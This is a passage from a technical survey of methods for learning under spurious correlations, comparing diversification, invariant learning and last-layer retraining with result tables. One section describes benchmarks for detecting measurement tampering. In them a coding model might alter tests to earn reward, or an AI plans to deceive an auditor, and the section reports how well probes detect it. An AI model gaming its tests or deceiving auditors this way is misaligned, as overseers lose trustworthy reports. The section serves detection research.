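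They tested DivDis on complete correlations, which they created by removing the mismatched groups from the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Label and spurious feature | Guessing | ERM | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and background (Waterbirds) | 50.0% | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth and lipstick (CelebA) | 50.0% | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| Attractiveness and smiling (CelebA) | 50.0% | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
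| Contradiction and negation words (MNLI) | 33.3% | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |

DivDis had an advantage here, because its unlabelled data included the mismatched groups and the other methods had no such examples. Training two networks independently and choosing between them in the same way gave only 36.0% on Waterbirds, so the labels used for choosing do not explain DivDis's result. DivDis with four labelled examples from the target data also did better than last-layer retraining with 128, although retraining did not use the unlabelled pictures.

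The benefit is smaller when the training data contain exceptions. On the ordinary version of CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% worst-group accuracy. A method that gives more weight to difficult examples reached 81.1% when its settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, but 40.6% when they were chosen by average accuracy.

### D-BAT: maximal disagreement

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first uses ERM. The second, in their method D-BAT, fits the same labelled data while minimizing its agreement with the first on unlabelled data:

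A = −log[p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)],

where pᵢ(y) is the probability that network i assigns to label y. The expression in brackets is the probability that the two networks give different labels if each draws its label independently. When both are 99% confident in the same label, that probability is about 0.02 and the penalty is 3.9. When they are equally confident in opposite labels, the penalty is only 0.02.

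Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both match the label on every training example. If the first network uses only colour, the second uses only shape, as long as the unlabelled data contain the combinations of colour and shape missing from training.

They also tested unlabelled data that differed from the test data. For the pictures of cars and trucks joined to digits, for example, they replaced the vehicles with frogs, cats and other objects. The table shows the test accuracy of whichever of the two networks had the higher validation accuracy.

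| Task | ERM | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, joined to a digit | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Cars and trucks, joined to a digit | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in different visual styles, D-BAT made almost no difference (50.4% to 51.1%).

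Unlabelled data that look very different from the training data can introduce a new shortcut. The second network may learn to tell the two sets apart, then use the same feature as the first network on the training data and reverse the first network's predictions on the unlabelled data. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when this shortcut is easier to learn than another feature.

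### How often the features conflict

D-BAT and DivDis make different assumptions about the unlabelled data. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the core and spurious features point to different labels on every unlabelled example. DivDis's penalty is lowest when the features are independent, in which case they conflict on half the examples if both are balanced.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this by varying the share of conflicting examples. On images of digits joined to vehicles, each method was most accurate at the share it assumes, and its accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points at other shares. Both methods fell to chance accuracy as the share approached zero.

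They also calculated the second predictor for a two-dimensional problem where the first predictor uses the spurious feature. If every unlabelled example is a conflict, D-BAT's second predictor uses the core feature, while the second predictor of a sequential version of DivDis uses an equal mixture of both features. If half are conflicts, DivDis learns the core feature and D-BAT learns the exact opposite of the first predictor. That opposite predictor gets every training example wrong, so D-BAT can learn it only if the disagreement penalty outweighs the training loss. A small weight on the penalty should therefore reduce the problem.

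Waterbirds suits DivDis well. Lee and colleagues used the validation pictures as unlabelled data, and about half of these show a bird on the wrong background. Data from a hospital or a website might contain far fewer examples that break the spurious correlation.

### ACE: selective disagreement

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to remove the dependence on one particular share. Their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), encourages disagreement only on the unlabelled examples where the heads are already most likely to disagree. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled examples on which the features conflict. With two heads and labels 0 and 1, each step works as follows:

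1. Both heads learn the correct labels on the labelled data.
2. For each unlabelled example, multiply the first head's probability of 0 by the second head's probability of 1. Do the same for the opposite combination.
3. For each combination, select the k examples with the highest product, where k follows from the lower bound.
4. Treat the selected disagreements as if they were true labels, and train both heads to be more confident in them.

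The loss on the unlabelled data is

(1/k) Σ₍₀,₁₎ [ℓ(0, f₁) + ℓ(1, f₂)] + (1/k) Σ₍₁,₀₎ [ℓ(1, f₁) + ℓ(0, f₂)],

where each sum covers the k examples selected for that combination. Other unlabelled examples add nothing to the loss, so the heads remain free to agree on them. The lower bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads first separate on the clearest cases.

Daniels and colleagues prove that a correct pair of heads, one for each feature, reaches the lowest ACE loss whenever the true mix rate is at least the assumed bound for each combination. DivDis and D-BAT lack this property at most mix rates. For example, if two balanced features conflict on 10% of the examples, the correct pair has a mutual information of 0.53 bits, which DivDis would penalize. However, an incorrect pair can also reach the lowest ACE loss, so the result does not guarantee that training finds the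 right features.

They compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations, including versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MNLI, and varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1. They measured accuracy on both the core and the spurious feature, because both are valid interpretations of the training labels. With a bound of 0.1, ACE did best when the true mix rate was 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it did best at mix rates of at least 0.5 and poorly at lower rates. ACE therefore works over a wider range of mix rates than the earlier methods, but the user still needs a reasonable estimate of the mix rate.

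The comparison may understate how well D-BAT can perform. Daniels and colleagues gave its disagreement penalty a weight of 0.01 to 0.3, though they noted that D-BAT's developers had found weights of 0.0001 to 0.01 effective.

One way to estimate the mix rate is to try several bounds and keep the highest one that does not noticeably increase the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on the artificial datasets and a moderate one on photographs. Daniels and colleagues knew the true mix rates when they chose the threshold for a noticeable increase, so the threshold may not carry over to other data.

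They also tested the ordinary version of Waterbirds, whose training data include mismatched pictures. The second column shows how accurately the other head identified the background, which was not labeled in training.

| Method | Bird | Background | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
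| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage is in separating the background from the bird. Its worst-group accuracy is only slightly higher than DivDis's, and Lee and colleagues had reported at least 81.0% for DivDis on the same benchmark. Differences in tuning probably explain much of the gap between the two DivDis results, since Daniels and colleagues chose settings without labels from the target data.

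### Detecting tampered measurements

Complete correlation also arises when people train an AI system on measurements of an outcome instead of the outcome itself. A programming model that earns a reward for passing tests might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for studying this problem. Each has a trusted set, in which the measurements always match the true outcome, and an untrusted set, in which they sometimes do not. Among examples whose measurements are all positive, the task is to distinguish real positives, where the outcome is good, from fake positives, where it is bad.

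In one dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector's code overwrites the other two measurements. Another dataset consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive an auditor. Roger and colleagues created the tampering themselves, so the datasets do not show how a trained system would tamper with measurements.

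On the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "every measurement is positive" fit the labels equally well. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE with the untrusted set as unlabelled data. They encouraged the two heads to disagree only about cases where the measurements are positive but the outcome is bad, because a good outcome almost always produces positive measurements. The head to use is the outcome head, which should be the one that predicts "no" when the two disagree.

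ACE distinguished real from fake positives better than DivDis on both datasets, and both beat simple baselines. The best method was a probe that learns to recognize failed tampering from untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another. It reached an AUROC of 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds but was further behind on the stories.

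ACE did not use the measurements in the untrusted set, so it might still work if tampering always succeeded and left no contradictions. But the assumed mix rate of 0.1 was close to the actual share of fake positives (10% of the diamond examples and 13% of the stories). Someone monitoring a real system would not know that share. The untrusted examples were also harder in general, and Daniels and colleagues note that this could make heads disagree for reasons unrelated to tampering.

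### Several reward hypotheses

The same idea can help an agent that has learned to go to the end of a CoinRun level instead of the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end explore 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. From these observations, their algorithm produced two hypotheses about the reward, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by comparing two images, which provides one bit of information. The agent then trained in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

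| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed script that keeps moving right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Trained on the average of both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Trained on the coin hypothesis | 71.7% |

The agent trained on the coin hypothesis also turned back for a coin it had passed, which the ordinary agent did not do. Part of the improvement may come from its extra training in the new levels, since the ordinary agent had none.

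Armstrong and colleagues called their algorithm ACE but described it only as proprietary, so other researchers could not reproduce the result from the paper. Several members of the team later worked on the 2025 ACE paper, which gives a loss function for classifiers and describes the method as "patent pending". That paper does not repeat the CoinRun experiment.

### Useless differences and split concepts

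The main objection to all these methods is that predictors can differ without any of them learning the core feature. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may stay accurate on the labelled data while disagreeing about something unrelated to the task. Teney and colleagues add that too few predictors may leave core and spurious features mixed together, while too many may divide the core feature among several predictors.

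When a dataset has two prominent features, the heads can separate them well. With ACE on Waterbirds, one head identified the bird and the other the background, each with over 90% accuracy. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes a similar result for a diverse set of classifiers on top of an ordinary network's representation, in which the pictures closest to each classifier's reference point shared a theme, such as birds on land or birds in water. But DivDis's second head matched the background only 72.9% of the time, so it probably mixed the two features.

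Separation is harder with more features. On the larger collages, Lee and colleagues found that using four DivDis heads instead of two raised the best accuracy from 63.9% to 73.0% for house numbers and from 61.8% to 69.2% for clothing. The best accuracy for photographs stayed close to chance, at 52.7%. Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from using more than two predictors, even though they assumed the user always picks the best one.

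They also found that replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points on Waterbirds and Office-Home. Without changing the training data, they could design unlabelled data on which one architecture succeeded and another did no better than chance, and then reverse the result with different unlabelled data. Disagreement rules out the feature the first predictor uses, but the network's biases still determine which feature the second one learns.

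The results on medical images are encouraging but do not resolve the objection. D-BAT and DivDis both scored over 90% on tumours from a new hospital, compared with about 80% for ERM. The researchers did not specify which features the heads should separate in those images, so higher accuracy alone does not show that the heads did so.

### Diverse features instead of diverse predictions

Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, separate learning features from deciding which ones to trust. Their method, DOREEN, aims to learn a representation whose features are both informative and diverse. It trains several networks together and penalizes similar features, both within a network and between networks. It then joins the networks' representations, freezes them, and trains a new classifier with an invariant learning method such as V-REx.

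The penalty uses the determinant of a matrix of similarities between features. For two features with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Training favours a larger determinant, so a network gains little from learning colour in several features.

*Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* describes an earlier method that learns features in rounds. Each round prevents the network from using the features it has already found, and a final round combines them all. Leng and colleagues could not run this method on data with a complete correlation, because it needs examples that are misclassified using the first features, and there were none. DOREEN does not need such examples.

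They compared three versions of Colored MNIST and reported the lowest accuracy over three test environments, in which colour matches the label 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The first three methods in the table use V-REx to train the final classifier. The method in the last row instead uses data from the test distribution to select one of the gradient-penalty predictors.

| Method | Colour more accurate in training | Digit more accurate in training | Colour always right in training |
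|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary networks | 65.4% | 82.5% | 51.5% |
| Gradient penalty, new classifier | 65.3% | 84.0% | 51.9% |
| DOREEN | 69.6% | 85.8% | 56.7% |
| Gradient penalty, selected predictor | 11.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |

Selecting a predictor failed badly when colour was the more accurate feature. Every predictor has to fit the training labels, and the digit fits them less well than colour, so the set probably contained no predictor that relied mainly on the digit. Label noise does not always have this effect. In a two-dimensional problem, Lee and colleagues added noise to the core feature and DivDis still found it. But DivDis also used unlabelled data in which the two features sometimes predicted different labels, whereas the gradient penalty uses only the training data.

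DOREEN's gain in the last column is also modest. Its best accuracy across a grid of penalty settings was 56.7% and its worst was 54.2%, while a classifier that used only the digit would be right 90% of the time. V-REx could not identify the digit from the training data in that column, so Leng and colleagues trained the final classifier with access to data from the test distribution.

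## Comparisons with ordinary training

Researchers have mostly tested invariant and orthogonal feature learning on datasets built to make ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), fail. A fairer test tunes ERM as carefully as the other methods and includes datasets that weren't designed around a shortcut. In such tests, most of the advantage over ERM disappears, and much of what remains comes from the final classifier.

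### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had helped develop IRM a year earlier, published the first large comparison of this kind, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their software, DomainBed, trains every method under the same conditions on seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, rotated digits, Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, and four collections of objects in different styles or from different sources. Each dataset has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. DomainBed holds out one environment at a time for testing and trains on the others. All methods receive the environment labels, but ERM does not use them.

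For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They chose among these by accuracy on one of three kinds of validation data: held-back images from the training environments, each training environment left out in turn, or images from the test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets.

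| Method | Validation on training environments | Validation on a left-out training environment | Validation on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| The same, within each label value | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

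No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. ERM also outscored the best previously published results on four of the datasets. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. They acknowledge that the same techniques might also improve some rival methods.

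### How validation data decide the ranking

On Colored MNIST, IRM's accuracy was 51.8%, 36.3% or 70.2%, depending on the validation data. ERM's was 52.0%, 34.2% or 58.5%.

These scores average over three test environments, only one of which is hard. For the two test environments where colour usually matches the label, the training data include the reversed environment. Colour then predicts the label only about half the time in training, so ERM uses the digit. When the reversed environment is used for testing, colour predicts the label 85% of the time in training. A network that used the digit in the first two cases and colour in the third would score 75%, 75% and 10%. The average is about 53%, which is close to ERM's score.

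In the hard case, validation on images from the training environments selects the wrong model, because a network that classifies by colour scores 85% on them and one that classifies by digit scores 75%. Choosing the settings with the highest score will therefore make IRM's penalty too weak to matter. Holding out a training environment for validation does not help either, because only one then remains for training and IRM needs at least two to compare. On images from the test environment, the digit network scores 75% and the colour network 10%, but a user who had labelled images from that environment could train on them.

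Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Any such rule depends on an assumption about how later data will relate to the training data, and that assumption cannot be confirmed from the training data.

### Why gains on Colored MNIST do not carry over

With validation on the test environment, IRM's average was slightly higher than ERM's, but only because of its 11.7-point lead on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

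In Colored MNIST, unlike the other datasets, the link between colour and label changes between environments, which is the kind of change IRM is designed to detect. Moving from photographs to sketches changes how a giraffe looks, but probably reveals little about which incidental features are unreliable. The core feature also determines the label in such pictures, and Ahuja and colleagues showed that ERM's solution can already satisfy IRM's constraint in that case.

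A third reason is that an invariance penalty can only discourage a network from using features. If a network misclassifies cartoons because it has never learned how cartoonists draw animals, removing features will not help. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubt that a network trained on photographs should be expected to recognize cartoons, and they note that collecting a few labelled cartoons would be easier.

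### WILDS

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as a new hospital or a later year. It includes a dataset only if ERM performed much worse on the official test data than on data like the training data. Measuring this drop fairly usually required changing the official split, and because of practical constraints, how to do this was decided separately for each dataset. *WILDS* leaves out the real shifts that caused no large drop, so its datasets are harder for ERM than a random sample of real shifts would be.

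Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared training objectives on six of these datasets, starting from networks that they had first trained by ERM:

| Task and measure | ERM | Group DRO | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital, accuracy | 74.3 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 71.6 |
| Toxic comments, worst-group accuracy | 55.5 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
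| Land use in satellite images, worst-region accuracy | 33.6 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| Animals at new camera traps, average F1 score over species | 28.2 | 28.5 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Product reviews, accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 51.1 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Microscope images of cells, accuracy | 30.2 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 29.9 |

On the tumours, the standard deviations were six to eight points, so the differences mean little. The only clear gain was on toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious feature. Three quite different objectives reached almost the same score on that task, so something they share, such as how they sample the groups, may matter more than the penalties.

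### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues had found that a network can rely on the background and still represent the bird. Their remedy, last-layer retraining, uses this directly:

1. Train a network by ERM and discard its classifier w.
2. From held-out data with group labels, draw equally many examples from every group, which breaks the spurious link.
3. Fit a new linear classifier to Φ(x) on these examples.
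4. Repeat the last two steps ten times and average the weights.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used last-layer retraining to test representations. A method that beats ERM because it learns better features should stay ahead after both networks get a new last layer, while the gap should close if the advantage lies in the classifier.

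Retraining the last layer closed the gap between ERM and group DRO on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy went from 68.8% to 91.1% for ERM and from 90.6% to about 90% for group DRO. Across six image and text datasets, no method for improving worst-group accuracy kept a lead over ERM of more than one or two points afterwards. The best group DRO networks gained almost nothing from retraining, so their classifiers must already have weighted the features well. This agrees with the test by Deng and colleagues in which group DRO lost its advantage on CelebA once they refitted the classifier to biased data.

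Experiments with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave similar evidence. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay scored about five points lower than ERM with the best setting, but it scored highest after retraining. Training had not removed the spurious feature either, since a linear classifier could still identify the background from a Waterbirds network with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%.

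These comparisons give retraining an advantage because it fits a classifier to the validation set, which most rival methods use only to choose settings. Retraining also needs examples from every group, including pictures that break the correlation.

The benefit is less consistent outside the standard benchmarks. Izmailov and colleagues found that chest X-ray networks were often hard to improve this way. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, retraining raised the worst-region score on satellite images from 33.6% to 42.0%, perhaps partly because the held-out images were more recent than the training ones. But it lowered the camera-trap score from 28.2 to 23.2 and the review score from 51.1% to 48.0%.

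### What pretraining contributes

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice of training method. Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, but not on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, and training the whole network on Waterbirds before retraining the last layer raised this only to 92.9%. ConvNeXt Large, a larger and newer network pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, scored 94.0% without that extra training and 94.3% with it. Those classes include many of the Waterbirds species, so the network had already learned the core feature from the ImageNet labels.

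ConvNeXt Large, given a further round of ImageNet training, then ordinary training and a new last layer, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Earlier specialized methods had all scored lower, but they had used weaker networks. The best network not trained on CelebA scored 88.3% on it, so training on the dataset helped more there than on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50 with random starting weights was not competitive on Waterbirds.

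Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning. This affects how to read many other methods' results, because a high Waterbirds score may mostly reflect how well a method uses features learned in pretraining.

Across architectures, the networks with the highest ordinary accuracy also tended to have the highest worst-group accuracy after retraining. Chest X-rays were the exception.

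### Whitening before a linear probe

If the fault lies in the classifier, it might be correctable without group labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) propose whitening the representation before fitting the last layer, in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*. Their linear probe is a linear classifier on a finished representation.

The reason is that ordinary fitting makes some directions cheaper to use than others. With a penalty on large weights, training minimizes

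average loss + τ Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ,

where λₖ is the variance of the representation along its k-th main direction, vₖ is the size of that direction's contribution to the score, and τ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction a variance of 1. The same contribution then costs 25 times less if it comes from the background. Whitening makes the variances equal, so contributions of equal size cost the same. Training without an explicit penalty has a similar bias.

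Holstege and colleagues analyse data like Puli and colleagues' example, in which the spurious coordinate is five times as large as the core one. When the spurious coordinate matches the label 90% of the time, their formula for the whitened classifier gives a weight of 0.97 on the core coordinate and 0.004 on the spurious one. Least-squares regression on the two coordinates would give the same weights with unlimited data. Whitening thus removes the preference for large features but not for accurate ones. On the original Colored MNIST, where colour is the better predictor, a whitened classifier should still rely more on colour.

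In experiments by Holstege and colleagues, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over rescaling each coordinate separately. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MNLI. They suggest that MNLI's negation words may not correspond to a direction of large variance. They found much the same pattern with more recent pretrained networks, DINO for images and DeBERTa-v3 for text. However, DeBERTa-v3 had a much higher worst-group accuracy on MNLI than BERT.

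They then combined whitening with three existing methods that need different amounts of supervision:

| Method | Group labels it uses |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, with or without whitening | None; class-balanced validation accuracy sets the penalty |
| NeuronTune, which drops neurons that are unusually active when the network errs | None |
| Automatic feature reweighting, which gives more weight to examples the network finds hard | Half the validation set, for choosing settings |
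| Last-layer retraining | The whole validation set |

On Waterbirds, whitening improved the last two. Elsewhere it made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy compared with no preprocessing, except that NeuronTune lost 0.8 points on MNLI. The gain for last-layer retraining comes from a difficult version of the problem, in which Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with the same spurious correlation as the training set. The validation set contains only 13 waterbirds on land, so a balanced sample from it has at most 52 pictures.

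### Features that ordinary training misses

A new classifier can only use what the representation contains. Chen and colleagues prove that when a small convolutional network is trained with ERM on data from the two-bit model, it learns the core and spurious features at the same time, but learns the spurious one faster if that feature predicts the training labels better. The core feature may therefore remain weak when training is limited.

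IRMv1 does not repair this. With a strong penalty from the start, the network learns almost nothing, because an output near zero already satisfies the penalty. After enough ERM training, IRMv1 strengthens the core feature and weakens the spurious one. But if ERM has barely learned the core feature, the next IRMv1 step weakens that feature too. This fits the schedule Arjovsky and colleagues found for Colored MNIST, which kept the penalty low at first. The proofs cover a simplified network without nonlinear activations, so they are only suggestive for larger networks.

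Chen and colleagues propose FeAT, a method for learning more features before applying a penalty. After each round, it separates the training examples the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. The next round reduces the largest loss among the sets of misclassified examples, while keeping earlier classifiers accurate on the examples they got right. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 scored 59.8% with frozen features from ordinary training (ERM) and 70.6% with frozen FeAT features, compared with 72.0% for a network trained without the spurious link. In a version where the digit predicted the label better than the color did, IRMv1 scored 73.8% with ERM features and 82.3% with FeAT features.

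The benefit was much smaller on natural data. With last-layer retraining on the WILDS datasets, FeAT's features outperformed ERM's by 1.6 points on satellite images, 1.3 on reviews and 0.1 on tumours, and matched them on toxic comments. In theory ERM learns incomplete features, but FeAT added little to them on these tasks.

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks learn features uncorrelated with the label alongside those that predict it. A hidden neuron that responds mainly to one class gets most of its updates from that class's examples, so it also learns the other features in those examples. In a linear model, updates from the other class would cancel this effect. The uncorrelated features do little harm until their distribution changes. Balancing the groups probably would not remove them, since they are already uncorrelated with the label.

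### Penalizing the embedding

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, try to improve the representation (or embedding) and the classifier together. Their method, SCER, adds two terms to group DRO. Let Δ_spur be the average difference between the mean representations of two backgrounds within the same class, and Δ_core the average difference between two classes on the same background. For a classifier with weights β, the added loss is

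λ_spur · (β·Δ_spur)/s − λ_core · (β·Δ_core)/s,

where s is the standard deviation of the score β·h. The first term measures how far a change of background moves the score, and the second how far a change of bird moves it. The within-class penalty of BiasFlow also shrinks differences like Δ_spur, but it ignores the classifier. One oddity of SCER's first term is that it has a sign, so it keeps falling if the classifier starts to use the background in reverse. The group DRO loss has to prevent that.

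The table gives worst-group accuracy. SCER and group DRO use group labels for every training example, and last-layer retraining uses them on held-out data. IRM and maximum mean discrepancy need the data divided into environments. ERM uses no group labels in training, but Park and colleagues chose every method's settings, including ERM's, by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data.

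| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Toxic comments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 66.8% |
| IRM | 74.5% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 83.9% | 24.4% | 54.5% | 69.1% |
| Group DRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% | 76.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.0% | 90.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 74.0% | 76.8% |

IRM again differed little from ERM except on Waterbirds. SCER came first on all four datasets, but on Waterbirds it beat last-layer retraining by only 0.2 points, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3.

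Park and colleagues took all the results in their table except their own from an earlier benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Group DRO scores 78.6% on Waterbirds in this table, but Izmailov and colleagues obtained about 90.7% with the same kind of network by tuning the method and stopping training early. SCER beat that stronger version by 1.0 point on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 4.4 on MNLI.

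A test of the two added terms on CelebA has a similar weakness. With both terms switched off, the reported accuracy is 89.0%, the same as the borrowed figure for group DRO. Either term alone raises it to at least 91.0%, and both together raise it to 91.4% at best. If the 89.0% came from different code, part of the improvement may not come from the added terms.

Park and colleagues also show a two-dimensional map of the Waterbirds representations, in which SCER's points cluster by bird and ERM's cluster by background. This suggests that the features changed, but refitting the last layer of both networks, as Izmailov and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

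SCER can also run on inferred groups. Park and colleagues inferred groups for Colored MNIST with the environment inference method of Creager and colleagues, and these matched the true groups for over 95% of the images. Accuracy was 72.6% with SCER, 68.2% with group DRO and 58.5% with IRM. When the researchers lowered the match to about 70%, accuracy fell to 65.1%, 54.6% and 53.7%, respectively.

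## What strong correlation does to each method

The two-bit model shows how much evidence against a spurious feature remains as its correlation with the label gets stronger. The digit disagrees with the label with probability α = 0.25, and colour, the spurious feature, disagrees with probability β. Methods behave differently depending on whether β varies between environments, has the same nonzero value in all of them, or is zero in all of them.

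### When the correlation varies

Invariant learning needs evidence that β differs between environments. With n examples from each of two environments, the difference between the observed disagreement rates has a standard error of

√{[β₁(1 − β₁) + β₂(1 − β₂)] / n}.

Setting the true difference equal to two standard errors gives

n = 4[β₁(1 − β₁) + β₂(1 − β₂)] / (β₁ − β₂)².

| Disagreement rates | Examples needed per environment | Expected exceptions |
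|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 100 | 10 and 20 |
| 1% and 2% | about 1,200 | 12 and 24 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 12,000 | 12 and 24 |

A stronger correlation hardly changes the number of exceptions needed, but it makes them rarer, so collecting them takes more data. Two standard errors is also a lenient threshold, since a difference that large would appear in only about half of samples this size.

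This count applies when someone already suspects colour and compares its error rates directly. IRMv1 has to detect the variation through its penalty, which shrinks faster than the difference between the rates. For the best predictor based on colour alone, the penalty before weighting is 0.0098 at error rates of 10% and 20%, but only 0.000002 at 0.1% and 0.2%. The weight λ needed for the digit to have a lower total of loss and weighted penalty than colour rises from about 24 to about 370,000.

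Sampling error gives the digit a penalty too, because its observed error rate differs slightly between two finite samples. This penalty averages about 0.19/n for any β. At rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, the digit therefore looks, on average, at least as unstable as colour until n reaches about 90,000. This roughly matches Zhou and colleagues' finding that the data needed grows with the inverse square of the separation between environments.

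Experiments show the same dependence on sample size. In *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), IRMv1 and V-REx came to behave like ERM on Colored MNIST as the training set shrank, while a meta-learning variant of IRM still made invariant predictions. IRMv1 also failed when the images had a second spurious feature, a patch of noise whose position correlated with the label.

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) compares IRM with ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST, using between 1,000 and 60,000 training images. IRM did better on three of them. In the version where a hidden factor linked colour to the label, IRM's error rate was 45%, which was lower than ERM's 70% but close to the 50% expected from guessing. The paper suggests that handling correlations of this kind may require more data.

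The sample count may also explain why Grunenwald and colleagues found that a small difference between environments was often enough. Each of their environments had about 40,000 book reviews, and the inserted word agreed with the label in 85% of them on average. With that many reviews, a difference of half a percentage point in the agreement rate between two environments equals two standard errors. With 400 reviews per environment, the difference would have to be about five points.

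### When the correlation is constant

IRM does not discard colour if β is the same in every training environment. Suppose β is 0.15 in both training environments. The average label for each combination of the digit and colour bits is then the same in both, so one classifier that uses both bits is optimal in each environment and satisfies IRM's constraint. Its loss is 0.22, compared with 0.375 for a classifier that uses the digit alone. IRM therefore selects the same predictor as ERM, and that predictor fails if the link between colour and label later reverses.

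Changing the penalty does not help. The predictor has equal losses and equal gradient variances in the two environments, so V-REx and Fishr do not penalize it either, and neither does conditional matching.

Additional environments help only if β differs in at least one of them, and even a very large number may not be enough. Kamath and colleagues construct a continuously varying family of environments in which an invariance holds across infinitely many training environments but fails in the others. For example, a correlation that stays constant across a hundred similar hospitals could still change at the next one.

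Group labels solve this problem by identifying the spurious feature directly. If training weights the examples so that every combination of label and colour is equally common, colour agrees with the label half the time and gives no information about it. The best predictor then uses only the digit, even though the digit disagrees with the label more often than colour does in the original data. But this solution depends on very few examples. In a dataset of 10,000 images with β = 0.01, the roughly 100 images whose colour disagrees with the label receive half the total weight.

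### Estimation error

A standard result in regression describes the cost of having few exceptions. Suppose the label is

Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + noise of variance σ²,

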